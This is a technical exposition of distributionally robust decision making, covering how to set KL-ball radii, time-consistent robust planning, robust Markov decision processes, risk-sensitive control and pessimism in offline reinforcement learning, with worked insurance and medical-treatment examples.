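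A KL ball can also leave out models that easily pass the test. Suppose P0 gives floods a probability of zero, but the true probability is one in a thousand. Fifty records will then contain no flood 95% of the time, and a statistician who sees none picks P0, so the detection-error probability is 0.48. The true model is very hard to detect, yet its KL divergence from P0 is infinite, so every KL ball of finite radius around P0 excludes it. The detection argument therefore supports the size of the ball better than its shape. Anderson and colleagues call the test too simple by design, since it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely and counts both mistakes as equally bad.

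### Cross-validation

Machine learning researchers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, use the rest to find the robust decision for each candidate radius, and keep the radius whose decisions have the lowest average loss on the part set aside, usually after repeating this for many splits. Choosing the radius this way targets good average performance and gives no bound on disappointment.

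Cross-validation gives no protection in the insurance example either. It sets aside each of the fifty records in turn and tests the decision based on the other 49. Below a radius of 0.042, the decision maker never insures, and her average loss is 1. Above 0.069, she always insures and pays 2. Between the two, her average loss is 2.8. When the record set aside is a loss, the other 49 contain only four losses, so she goes uninsured and loses 10. When it isn't, the others contain five, so she insures needlessly and pays 2. Cross-validation therefore picks a radius below 0.042, which leads to the same decision as ignoring robustness.

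The method helps more when decisions are complicated enough to overfit, because a moderate radius can lower the average loss on new data. But testing on records held out at random doesn't measure how a decision would perform after the data source changes, since those records come from the same source as the rest. Holding out whole years or sites is better if past differences between them resemble future changes.

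The table compares the methods on the same fifty records.

| Source of the radius | Radius | Worst expected loss | Insure at 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error of 0.2, KL ball | 0.031 | 1.82 | no |
| 95% coverage, KL ball | 0.038 | 1.92 | no |
| Cross-validation, KL ball | below 0.042 | below 1.97 | no |
| 95% empirical likelihood, reverse ball | 0.038 | 2.03 | yes |
| Detection error of 0.1, KL ball | 0.074 | 2.33 | yes |
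| Chance constraint at 5%, KL ball | 3.00 | 10 | yes |

Apart from the chance constraint, the methods roughly agree on how wide a range of uncertainty remains after fifty records. They disagree about whether to buy insurance because its price falls within that range, so a small change of convention can reverse the decision.

### Fixing an acceptable loss instead

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, does without a radius. The decision maker names an acceptable expected loss τ, somewhat above the lowest nominal one, and looks for the decision that stays close to τ under the widest range of models. In Yan and colleagues' KL version, she solves

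minimise over x and λ ≥ 0: λ, subject to E_Q[L(x)] ≤ τ + λ × KL(Q||P0) for every Q.

Here λ measures fragility, the most that the expected loss can overshoot τ per unit of divergence. Moving the divergence to the left-hand side bounds the penalty objective by τ, so the constraint holds exactly when the entropic risk of L(x) at λ is at most τ. The method finds the decision that meets the target with the smallest λ. Unlike a ball, it bounds the expected loss under every model with finite divergence, and the bound weakens gradually as the divergence grows.

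Suppose the target τ is 1.5. Insurance costs 2, so it can't meet the target. Going uninsured meets it at λ = 11.4. If the true loss probability is 0.3, the divergence is 0.154 and the bound on the expected loss is 1.5 + 11.4 × 0.154 = 3.25. The true expected loss is 3. In large samples, the true divergence is below 0.038 about 95% of the time, and whenever it is, the expected loss is at most 1.94.

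When τ rises to 2, the decision maker switches to buying insurance, because it now meets the target with no fragility. Accepting more loss in the nominal case lets her buy more protection, while a target below the price of protection rules it out. Someone who sets τ low because she is worried about losses can therefore end up without the protection she wants.

Yan and colleagues find a solution by bisection on λ. For each trial value, they minimise the average of exp((L − τ)/λ) and check whether the minimum is at most 1. Minimising the average rather than its logarithm avoids the biased batch gradients described earlier.

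The first of the method's three test problems was a classification task on HIV-1 data, with the mix of classes changed between training and testing. With τ 10% above the lowest training loss, performance fell as the shift grew, much as it did for ordinary training, but stayed better throughout. With τ 50% above, performance did not noticeably decline as the shift grew, but it was worse on the training distribution.

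The second used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed training images until the most common class had a hundred times as many as the rarest, and tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The robust model allowed only the class frequencies to change.

| Training method | Average accuracy, % | Accuracy on worst class, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0 | 14.7 |
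| DRO based on CVaR | 53.7 | 10.5 |
| KL robust satisficing | 61.8 | 50.3 |
| LDAM, a method for unbalanced classes | 59.6 | 9.5 |
| LDAM with KL robust satisficing | 70.7 | 61.0 |

With an imbalance of ten to one, the average gain over ordinary training was only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gain was 3 points at the stronger imbalance, but every method still scored zero on its worst class. The third problem was to compress credit records equally well for two education groups. A looser target made the two groups' errors more equal but raised the average error.

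These are good results for a method with one easily stated setting, but τ is no more tied to the evidence than an arbitrary radius is. Setting the target 10% above the lowest training loss allows the same percentage margin with fifty records as with a million. Like a KL ball, the bound also gives no protection against outcomes missing from the data.

### Separate allowances for sampling error and change

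The photograph experiment shows why a radius set for sampling error doesn't also protect against a change in distribution. The thinned training set has about 12,400 images, so the 95% coverage radius for its ten class frequencies is 0.0007. The balanced test set has a divergence of 0.91 from the training frequencies, over a thousand times the radius. Adding training images with the same imbalance would shrink the radius further without reducing the shift.

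A radius meant to cover sampling error should shrink as 1/n, but one meant to cover change over time, or a flaw that more data won't correct, should stay fixed as the data grow. Hansen and Sargent draw a similar distinction by using separate penalties. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes their 2007 version, in which one penalty is for errors in the model given some hidden state and the other is for errors in the probabilities of that state. More data can gradually reduce doubt about those probabilities without resolving doubt about the model.

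Adding the radii for sampling error and for changes after the data end understates the danger, because safety margins grow with the square root of the radius. Suppose the decision maker uses the 95% empirical likelihood radius of 0.038 for sampling error and 0.1 for later changes. The past loss probability could have been as high as 0.203, and a KL ball of radius 0.1 around that figure reaches 0.399, so the worst expected loss is 3.99. A single ball of radius 0.138 around the observed frequencies gives only 2.88. For small balls, a better rule is to add the square roots of the radii and square the sum, which gives a radius of 0.262 here and a worst expected loss of 3.72.

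With 5,000 records and the same loss frequency, the two-step figure falls from 3.99 to 2.70. It cannot fall below 2.57, the worst case for a change of radius 0.1 from a perfectly known starting point.

A stable record doesn't determine how much change to allow for. If there are records from several sites or periods, the divergences between them are a natural guide, but sampling noise inflates them. Two sets of fifty records from the same unchanged source have a divergence of about 0.02 on average. Without such a history, the decision maker can work backwards from the decision. Suppose insurance is worth buying if the future loss probability exceeds 0.2, which is double the current rate. An engineer who knows how the equipment ages can judge whether the failure rate could plausibly double, without having to estimate a KL divergence.

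## Decisions over time: when robust plans stay consistent

A firm that goes uninsured this year must decide again next year, when it will know more. The standard model for repeated choices like this is the Markov decision process. In each period the system is in some state, the decision maker picks an action, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Let V(s) be the lowest expected total loss from state s onwards, with each period's loss counting for a fraction δ of what it would have counted one period earlier. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

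V(s) = minimum over actions a of E_P0[ℓ + δV(s′)],

where ℓ is this period's loss and s′ is the next state. The equation breaks the search for a policy into one-period choices, which a computer can solve by working backwards. This works because a plan that minimises expected loss today is still the best plan tomorrow, whatever happens in between. Some robust objectives lack this property.

### Spending a divergence budget over two years

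Suppose the equipment can fail in each of two years, independently under P0, with a loss of 10 each time. A model Q of both years consists of a first-year loss probability and a second-year loss probability for each first-year outcome. The chain rule splits its divergence in the same way:

KL(Q||P0) = (first-year divergence) + (average under Q of the second-year divergence, given the first-year outcome).

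When someone guards against every model in a KL ball around the two-year distribution, the radius limits the total divergence that an imagined opponent can divide between the years. A second-year distortion counts toward this limit in proportion to the probability that Q gives to the first-year outcome before it. For example, with a radius of 0.1, the opponent can leave the first year unchanged and use a divergence of 1.0 in the second year if the first brought a loss, because a first-year loss has a probability of only 10%. This raises the probability of a second-year loss after a first-year loss to 0.689.

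If the total loss is the sum of the yearly losses, the opponent does best by allocating 0.05 to each year, just as each independent contract got an equal share of the radius when a single ball covered an insurer's whole portfolio. The table compares this with two alternatives for someone who stays uninsured throughout, ignoring discounting.

| Objective | Worst loss probability in each year | Value of going uninsured for two years |
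|---|---|---|
| One ball of radius 0.1 over both years | 0.207 | 4.13 |
| A separate ball of radius 0.1 in each year | 0.257 | 5.14 |
| A penalty with λ = 8.81 | 0.257 | 3.38 |

The worst model under separate balls has a total divergence of 0.2, so it lies outside the single ball. But the single ball contains models that the separate balls exclude, such as the one with a loss probability of 0.689 after a first loss.

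### How a planner comes to abandon her own plan

Anna, who uses KL balls of radius 0.1, must bear the first year's risk but can buy cover for the second year at a price of 2.2. She makes her plan at the start, using one ball over both years. If she plans to buy cover, the worst-case distribution puts all the allowed divergence in the first year, and her worst expected loss is 2.57 + 2.2 = 4.77. If she plans to go without cover, her worst expected loss is 4.13. Making the purchase depend on the first year's outcome also gives a worst expected loss above 4.13, so she plans to go without.

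A year later she reconsiders. If she draws a new ball of radius 0.1 around the second year's distribution, her worst expected loss without cover is 2.57. That is more than 2.2, so she buys the cover she had decided against. Nothing about the equipment has changed, but the second year now has its own budget instead of sharing one with the first year, as it did in her original plan.

Anna could instead keep her original set of models and update each one by Bayes' rule, but this makes the reversal worse. One model gives a first-year loss a probability of 0.005 and makes a second loss certain after a first. Its divergence is 0.085 for the first year plus 0.005 × 2.303 for the second, about 0.096 in total, so it is in the ball. Her worst expected loss for the second year is therefore 10 if a first-year loss occurs. It is 2.67 if no loss occurs, and she buys cover in both cases.

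Ben, who uses a penalty with λ = 8.81, does not have this problem. Going without cover in the second year adds 1.69 to his valuation, both at the start and when that year arrives. Cover costs 2.2, so he declines it both times.

### The tower property

Let R0 be today's measure of risk and R1 the measure that the decision maker will use next year, given what she then knows. The tower property requires that

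R0(L) = R0(R1(L)).

In words, she can replace every future situation with next year's assessment of it and get the same answer today. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that this is equivalent to requiring that if one position will look at least as risky as another next year in every situation, it must look at least as risky today.

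Expected loss has the tower property by the law of iterated expectations. So does the entropic risk measure with a fixed λ, since

exp(R1(L)/λ) = E_P0[exp(L/λ), given the first year's outcome],

and averaging this over first-year outcomes gives E_P0[exp(L/λ)]. A KL ball of fixed radius fails the test. Anna's two-year ball gives 4.13, but applying a one-year ball twice gives 5.14. Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk fail as well.

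Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that very few time-consistent measures are also law invariant, meaning that today's risk depends only on the probability distribution of the final loss. They assume monotonicity and translation invariance, that a loss of zero has zero risk, and that any loss with positive probability has positive risk. The measure must then belong to the entropic family, which includes the expected loss and the largest possible loss as limits. Convexity rules out the family's risk-seeking members, which have negative λ. The original proof used an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough.

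Roughly, the reason is that a loss people learn about in the first year can have the same distribution as one they learn about in the second, so both years must use the same measure. The tower property then lets us replace any part of a gamble with its certain equivalent, which is how expected utility works. Translation invariance leaves only exponential utility or the expected loss, as in de Finetti's result.

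The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants caution to stay the same when the stakes double, a property called positive homogeneity. Within this family, only the expected loss and the largest possible loss have it. A decision maker who wants something between them must give up the tower property, law invariance or positive homogeneity.

Separate yearly balls are not law invariant. If Anna learned about both losses in the same year, a ball of radius 0.1 around their joint distribution would give 4.13. If she learns about one each year, the separate balls give 5.14, although the total loss has the same distribution. The penalty gives 3.38 in both cases. Beiglböck and colleagues consider law invariance a strong demand when information arrives gradually. They propose a weaker version that accounts for when news arrives, and show that it allows a wide choice of one-period measures to be applied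 one after another.

It isn't obvious that someone concerned only about a wrong model should care when news arrives. But separate balls let the opponent introduce a new error every year, which may be realistic for equipment that ages or a market that changes.

### An objection to constraint preferences, and a reply

The economists Epstein and Schneider criticized the use of a single KL ball over the whole future, which Hansen and Sargent call constraint preferences, because it can lead a decision maker to change plans. They argued that a set of models should be rectangular, meaning separable across dates and events, so that what the opponent does in one situation never limits what it can do in another. Anna's separate balls have this property, but her two-year ball doesn't.

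One way to repair the two-year ball is to add models until it becomes rectangular. In the original ball, the probability of a loss can reach 0.257 in the first year, 1 in the second year after a loss, and 0.267 in the second year after no loss. A rectangular set has to allow all three at once, which raises the worst expected loss from 4.13 to 7.12. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, reject this repair because the enlarged set is too big to be of interest. In their more general setting, adding the models removes the limit on future distortions.

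They reply that a decision maker who reconsiders shouldn't reopen questions about events that have already happened. The opponent's remaining budget, which they call continuation entropy, becomes part of the state, alongside things like the condition of the equipment. At each date, the opponent uses some of this budget on the next shock and assigns the rest to the possible outcomes, following the chain rule.

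In Anna's plan to go without cover, the opponent uses 0.05 in the first year and leaves 0.05 for the second, whatever happens. If she keeps to 0.05 for the second year, the worst expected loss for that year is 2.07. This is less than 2.2, so she carries out her plan.

(At a price of 2, this remedy needs one more condition. The original plan is still to go without, but 2.07 now exceeds the price, so she would change her mind if she had to choose between full cover and none. Hansen and Sargent assume that the order of moves between decision maker and opponent makes no difference. That holds here if she can buy partial cover, in which case she plans to keep about 91% of the second year's risk and has no reason to depart from the plan.)

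The remaining budget is an odd thing to carry forward because, as Hansen and Sargent acknowledge, it depends on which plan the decision maker was following and on outcomes that never occurred. They compare it to habits in consumption, which also make today's preferences depend on the past, though a habit can be computed from past consumption alone. They concede that she has to commit to the budget. But they point out that a fixed limit for each period also requires commitment, and that economists have no better explanation for that commitment.

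They also have a statistical reason for preferring one budget. How easily data can distinguish two models depends on the likelihood ratio over the whole sample, so a large error in one period can be as hard to detect as small errors in many. Separate limits for each period rule out that trade-off. This is a good argument for using one budget when choosing the set of models at the start, but a weaker one for Anna's behaviour a year later, because the figure of 0.05 then reflects her old plan rather than her evidence about the second year.

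Multiplier preferences avoid the issue by fixing λ. A suitable fixed λ leads to the same decisions as a budget because, along an optimal plan, a little more budget is worth the same to the opponent at every date. For Anna's plan this λ is 11.7. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, prove the equivalence in continuous time for a broad class of problems. The fixed penalty is easier to compute with because it needs one fewer state variable, but the matching λ changes with the problem, as it did for single decisions.

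### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers mostly took the other route and made the set rectangular. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) gives every state and action its own set of possible transition probabilities. The opponent may choose any member of that set each time the system visits that state and the decision maker takes that action, regardless of earlier choices. With a KL ball of radius ρ around each nominal distribution, the robust Bellman equation is

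V(s) = minimum over a and λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P0[exp((ℓ + δV(s′))/λ)] }.

This is the one-period KL formula with future loss included in the loss. Tilting therefore raises the probability of states that lead to high future losses, as well as of high immediate losses. The best λ can differ between states and actions, as it did between options in a single decision.

To solve the equation, the analyst starts with any guess for V, puts it on the right-hand side, and repeats the calculation with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, the robust version also requires a search over one number for each state and action, but Iyengar shows that this adds only modestly to the computation. He sets the radius with the chi-squared coverage formula, using the number of times each state-action pair appears in the past data, so a rarely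 tried action gets a larger ball.

Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the same approach independently, for routing aircraft, and Iyengar credits them with the first efficient methods for KL sets. He objects that they wrote down a robust Bellman equation without proving that its solution is the value of the robust problem, a result that requires rectangularity. Grand-Clément explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that the equation has exactly one solution for any closed and bounded set of transition probabilities, but that without rectangularity this solution need not be the worst-case value of any policy. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the robust problem is also strongly NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones.

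A weaker form of rectangularity keeps the choice of model independent across states but allows it to be linked across actions within a state. The decision maker may then gain by choosing at random, as the player facing Ellsberg's unknown urn gained by tossing a coin between red and black. If one model makes the first action bad and another makes the second bad, but no model makes both bad, randomising between the actions is a hedge. When each action has its own set of models, the opponent can make both actions bad, so randomising has no benefit.

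### What rectangularity costs

That freedom also makes rectangular sets conservative. Suppose the equipment is more likely to fail in one season, but nobody knows which. The loss probability is either 0.3 in winter and 0.1 in summer, or the reverse. Going uninsured all year has an expected loss of 4 under both models, while full cover costs 4.4, or 2.2 per season. A rectangular set must also allow 0.3 in both seasons, which raises the worst expected loss without cover to 6. The robust decision maker therefore buys full cover for 4.4 because of a combination that neither model allows.

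If she used only the two original models, she would plan to go uninsured. But in spring, the winter's outcome would not have ruled out either model, so her worst expected loss for the summer would be 3 and she would buy cover. Including the combination of two bad seasons keeps her plan consistent, but it means she buys extra insurance.

The rectangular model lets the opponent choose new transition probabilities at every visit, even though the true ones are often fixed but unknown. Iyengar proves that this makes no difference for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because the opponent's best response is also to choose the same probabilities each time. It does affect which policy is best, since a decision maker who faces fixed probabilities can learn from experience. She might go uninsured at first and buy cover only if losses turn out to be frequent. In the rectangular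 model she has no reason to do this, because a record of few losses doesn't restrict the probabilities the opponent can choose next.

The radius also has a different meaning when it applies to each period. Suppose the insurance problem continues forever and each year's loss counts for 90% of the previous year's. The value of never insuring is then:

| Set of models | Total discounted loss |
|---|---|
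| P0 only | 10 |
| One ball of radius 0.1 over the whole future, with later divergence discounted too | 14.5 |
| A ball of radius 0.1 every year | 25.7 |

Insurance at 2 a year costs 20 in total, so whether to buy it depends on which of the last two rows is used. Anyone who reports a radius for a sequential problem should say which period it covers.

Like any KL ball, these sets exclude transitions that P0 rules out, such as a machine going straight from good condition to total failure when the records show no such case. The Burg entropy, which gives the reverse KL ball, is therefore a useful alternative, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) includes it in its list of sets.

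### Risk-sensitive control

Control theorists were using exponential objectives in the early 1970s, three decades before Iyengar's paper. Howard and Matheson (1972) studied them in Markov decision processes, and Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) studied them in linear systems with normally distributed noise. The decision maker in these papers trusts the model but dislikes risk, and makes the same choices as someone who uses the penalty objective because they fear the model is wrong.

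The linear case shows in detail what this fear does to a decision. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its target, such as the temperature of a furnace. Each period the controller makes a correction u, and the next deviation is

y = x + u + w,

where w is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss in each period is x² + u², so both deviations and corrections are costly.

The cost of the future is quadratic in the next deviation, apart from a constant. Write it as p × y², and let m = x + u be the mean of y. A standard integral for the normal distribution gives

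λ log E_P0[exp(py²/λ)] = pm²/(1 − 2p/λ) − (λ/2) log(1 − 2p/λ).

If the controller did not account for misspecification, the future cost would be pm² + p. The penalty objective divides the first term by 1 − 2p/λ, which gives deviations more weight, so the controller corrects them more strongly. In the worst model, the noise tends to push the system further from its target.

The formula holds only if λ is greater than 2p. At or below that point, the average of exp(py²/λ) is infinite because the normal density doesn't shrink fast enough to offset its growth. Whittle called this neurotic breakdown. The future cost p rises as λ falls, so finding the critical value of λ requires solving the full problem. Minimising over u in the Bellman equation gives p² − p = 1/(1 − 2/λ), and the best correction is (p − 1) times the deviation, in the opposite direction.

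| Penalty λ | Correction as a share of the deviation | Long-run value per period |
|---|---|---|
| infinite (full trust in P0) | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 3.50 |
| 4 or less | no correction gives a finite value | infinite |

As λ approaches 4, the controller tries to cancel the whole deviation every period. Below 4, the opponent can add more loss than the penalty subtracts, whatever the controller does. An infinite value therefore means that the decision maker has asked for more robustness than any controller can provide. This lower limit on λ does not depend on evidence about the model, so an analyst who calibrates λ by statistical tests may get a value below it.

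In continuous time, with noise that moves the system in tiny steps, the adjustment is simpler. Hansen and colleagues show that the risk-sensitive Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only by the local variance of the future value, divided by 2λ. This is the variance term from the series for entropic risk, since the higher terms vanish over short intervals. They also point out that an opponent limited to finite divergence can change the system's average direction but not its volatility. An observer who watched the path continuously could measure the volatility exactly, so a model with a different volatility has infinite divergence from P0.

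### When the ordinary controller is already robust

The stronger corrections require noise that can depend on the state. Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis*, prove that distributional robustness may not change the controller at all if the noise cannot depend on the state. H2 control is a standard design method that minimises the long-run average squared output of a linear system driven by random noise. They allow the true noise distribution to differ from the assumed one, but require the noise to have mean zero and be independent and identically distributed over time.

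In the example, a controller that corrects a share k of each deviation has a long-run average loss of

s × (1 + k²)/(2k − k²),

where s is the variance of the noise. The best k is 0.62 for every s, so it is also the best k for the worst s. With a KL ball of radius 0.1 around the noise distribution, the worst variance is 1.77, and the loss that the designer can guarantee rises from 1.62 to 2.87. The controller stays the same. (The value is finite at every radius, because the minimisation over λ never chooses one below the breakdown point.)

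Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues prove that the best controller doesn't depend on which of several noise sources is strongest, provided the controller observes the full state and no other restrictions apply. If an optimal ordinary H2 controller exists, it has the lowest loss for every noise covariance. It is therefore optimal for KL balls, Wasserstein balls and any other set of noise distributions with mean zero and bounded variance. Earlier work had established this under stronger assumptions about the system.

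An engineer who doubts only the size and shape of independent noise can therefore keep the ordinary controller and use the KL calculation to decide how much loss to plan for. The result doesn't extend to noise that is correlated over time or has an unknown mean, or to errors in the system's equations. It can also fail when the controller receives only some of the measurements or has limits on how strongly it can react, because the ordinary optimum may then be unavailable.

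## Learning from fixed data: the pessimism principle in reinforcement learning

A robust plan starts from a nominal model and a set of alternatives around it. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm has to build both from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records. Doctors will have used some treatments hundreds of times and others hardly at all, so the optimiser's curse favours a treatment that happened to do well in a few cases. A pessimistic algorithm instead judges each option by a value that the true one is unlikely to fall below. (This literature maximises rewards instead of minimising losses, so the worst case is now the lowest value.)

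### Two treatments, one barely tested

Suppose a new treatment cured both of the 2 patients who received it, while the standard treatment cured 80 out of 100. The new treatment has the higher observed cure rate, 100% compared with 80%, but a treatment that cures half of all patients has a one in four chance of curing the first two.

A lower confidence bound (LCB) corrects for this, and the reverse KL ball gives one. Let the radius be 3/n, where n is the number of patients who received the treatment. The new treatment has no recorded failures, so a cure rate of q has a divergence of −log q, and the lowest cure rate in a ball of radius 1.5 is exp(−1.5) = 0.22. For the standard treatment, the radius is 0.03 and the lowest cure rate is 0.69. By the Chernoff bound, each treatment's true cure rate has at most an exp(−3) chance, or about 5%, of lying below its lower bound. The standard treatment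 has the higher bound, so a pessimistic algorithm recommends it.

| Rule | New treatment, 2 of 2 | Standard treatment, 80 of 100 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cure rate | 1 | 0.80 | new |
| KL ball, radius 3/n | 1 | 0.70 | new |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 6/n | 1 | 0.70 | new |
| Total variation ball, radius √(3/(2n)) | 0.13 | 0.68 | standard |
| Reverse KL ball, radius 3/n | 0.22 | 0.69 | standard |

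The ordinary KL ball gives no protection here, because it can't add a failure that the records lack. The chi-squared ball has the same flaw. Small samples are the most likely to contain no failures, so robustness to reweighting, unlike pessimism about scarce data, can lead to the least cautious decisions where data are scarcest.

The total variation ball gives the same bound as Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a multiple of 1/√n from the observed average. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use bounds of this kind. In the standard rule, as Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) describe it in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of

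√(log(SA/η)/n),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and η is the accepted chance that any of the bounds fails. The logarithm widens the bounds so that they all hold together. With eleven treatments and η = 0.05, for example, the radius of the reverse ball would be log(11/0.05)/n, or 5.4/n. The bounds for the two treatments would then fall to 0.07 and 0.65.

### Why the learner pays only for doubt about a good policy

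Write V for the true value of a policy and V̂ for its lower bound. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest V̂. Compare it with some good policy that it could have chosen:

V(good) − V(chosen) = [V(good) − V̂(good)] + [V̂(good) − V̂(chosen)] + [V̂(chosen) − V(chosen)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher V̂ than the chosen one. The last bracket is never positive either, as long as V̂ really is a lower bound. What remains is

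V(good) − V(chosen) ≤ V(good) − V̂(good).

The loss is at most the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the good policy. If the standard treatment's true cure rate is 0.8 and the algorithm estimates it at 0.69, the treatment it chooses has a true cure rate at most 0.8 − 0.69 = 0.11 lower, however many badly tested alternatives there are.

Without pessimism, the last bracket can be large because it contains the optimiser's curse. Suppose doctors have tried ten new treatments on two patients each, and every treatment has a true cure rate of 0.5. There is a 94% chance that at least one treatment cured both its patients. An algorithm that goes by observed rates then recommends such a treatment and loses 0.3. At a radius of 3/n, the pessimistic algorithm never recommends one of these treatments, because a treatment tried on only two patients cannot have a lower bound above 0.22.

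The good policy in this argument need not be the best one. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the learner competes with every policy that the data cover well. If the new treatment's true cure rate is 0.95, the algorithm's cure rate is 0.15 lower, and its guarantee against that treatment is very weak. But it still does nearly as well as the standard treatment.

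An algorithm that maximises plain estimates needs good data on every policy it might choose. In an example from Jiang and Xie, each path through a tree of decisions is a separate policy. With twenty two-way decisions there are over a million paths, and no dataset of ordinary size covers them all. A pessimistic algorithm needs good data only on the states and actions that one good policy visits, which researchers call single-policy coverage. The bound on its loss from a state scales with the inverse square root of the good action's share of the records for that state, so the bound is ten times larger if that share is 1% than if it is 100%.

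For decisions over time, the algorithm applies the penalty at every step. It works backwards as in the Bellman equation, but subtracts an uncertainty term b(s,a) from the estimated value of taking action a in state s. Jiang and Xie show that the loss is then at most twice the expected discounted sum of these terms along the good policy's path. The factor of two arises because the estimate may already be too low by b before the algorithm subtracts another b.

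### The shape of the confidence set

The same data can support several valid lower bounds on a policy's expected reward, and some give better guarantees than others. Li and colleagues study problems where the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as a patient's age and dose, with unknown weights. Their algorithm forms a set of plausible weights and scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any weights in the set.

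Once the features are rescaled so that the data are equally informative about each of them, the confidence set can be a box, which limits the error in each weight separately, or a ball, which limits the total squared error. If each of the d errors is likely to be below c, the ball needs a radius of about c√d to allow for all of them at once. The box fits inside this ball, so it is never worse, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred features, the ball gives a penalty ten times as large as the box does for a policy that depends on only one feature, and the same penalty for a policy that depends equally on all of them. Li and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of sets, only the box has the best possible guarantee in every case they consider.

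In a table of separate states and actions, the box reduces to the ordinary LCB rule. The complaint that rectangular sets are too conservative concerned rectangles that an analyst builds by enlarging a smaller set, such as the one with a single bad season. It does not apply here, because the box is the smaller set.

### When a robust set delivers pessimism

DRO can serve as the lower confidence bound if its uncertainty set has the right shape and size. In *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2023) surround the estimated transition probabilities of each state and action with a set that shrinks as the number of visits N grows, then solve the robust Bellman equation. Unlike the sets in some earlier proposals, these are rectangular, which keeps the computation manageable.

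They analyse two choices of set. In the table, δ is the discount factor, ε is the acceptable loss compared with a good policy, and C measures how poorly the data cover that policy. The entries omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Set | Radius after N visits | Contains the true model? | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | √(S/N) | with high probability | S²C/((1 − δ)⁴ε²) |
| Chi-squared | 1/N | not necessarily | SC/((1 − δ)³ε²), in large datasets |

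The chi-squared set reduces the requirement by a factor of S/(1 − δ), which is 10,000 with S = 100 states and a discount factor of δ = 0.99. The reduced requirement also matches the lower bound for any algorithm, at least in how it grows as ε shrinks.

The gain comes from covering only the expected value of the next state, much as the empirical likelihood radius covers only the expected loss of a single decision. The sampling error in that value is about √(variance/N). A chi-squared ball of radius R lowers the expected value by about √(R × variance), so a radius proportional to 1/N gives a margin of the right size. The true distribution typically has a chi-squared divergence of about (S − 1)/N from its estimate. With enough states, it therefore lies outside a ball whose radius grows only with the logarithm of S. (Wang and Zou describe the chi-squared set as a subset of the total variation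 set, but their constants guarantee this only with about a hundred states or more.)

Wang and Zou go further and don't require the robust value to be a strict lower bound. They allow the last bracket in the decomposition to be slightly positive and prove that it stays small. This relaxation shrinks the first bracket.

In the example with two treatments, the chi-squared ball recommended the new one because its records showed no variation. If cure and failure are the possible next states, the new treatment's two records give its estimated value a variance of zero, and therefore a margin of zero. Wang and Zou give the lowest possible value to a state and action with no records, but after a single good outcome the chi-squared set contains only that outcome.

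The theorem avoids this problem by requiring a minimum amount of data. The dataset must have at least about

1/((1 − δ)SCμ²)

records, where μ is the smallest share of the data that belongs to any state and action in it. For the new treatment μ is 2/102, so 1/μ² is about 2,600. If we ignore the other factors, the theorem needs about 2,600 records, of which around 51 would be for the new treatment. Fifty-one cures in a row would be strong evidence. The guarantee is therefore sound, but it doesn't cover the situation in which pessimism matters most, an action with two lucky records. An analyst with a small dataset is safer with the total variation set or the reverse KL ball.

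### Scarce data and a changing world

A KL ball can also protect against changes in the world after the data end. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, reserve the ball for this purpose and deal with scarce data separately. Their algorithm computes the worst value over a KL ball of fixed radius ρ around the estimated transitions, then subtracts a penalty that depends on how much data there is.

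Robust offline learning can't reuse the penalty from ordinary offline learning. The ordinary value of an action is linear in the transition probabilities, so a small error in a probability has a proportionate effect. The worst value over a KL ball is nonlinear and can change sharply when there is an error in a small probability, as the flood example showed.

This sensitivity shows up in the amount of data the algorithm needs, which Shi and Chi bound, up to logarithms, by

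SC/(P_min(1 − δ)⁴ρ²ε²).

Here C measures coverage of the best robust policy, including where it might go in a changed environment, and P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the policy meets under the nominal model. If that probability is one in a thousand, the factor 1/P_min makes the bound a thousand times larger. This factor is unavoidable for large balls. Shi and Chi prove that when ρ is about log(1/P_min), every algorithm needs data proportional to 1/P_min. A ball of that size includes models in which the rarest transition is almost certain, so the answer depends on whether the dataset contains that transition.

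The bound is less informative for small balls. It grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, even though a radius of zero gives the ordinary offline problem, which needs only a finite amount of data. Their lower bound for small radii has no term that grows this way. They also mention later work that uses a simulator instead of a fixed dataset, where the amount of data required stops depending on ρ once the ball is small enough.

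The two treatments show why both kinds of caution are necessary. Suppose the hospital wants protection against a change of KL radius 0.1 in the patients it treats. If the algorithm places a KL ball of that radius around each observed rate, the worst-case rates are 1 for the new treatment and 0.60 for the standard one, so it recommends the new treatment. If it first takes the lower bounds of 0.22 and 0.69 and then places a ball around each, the worst-case rates are 0.06 and 0.48, so it recommends the standard treatment.

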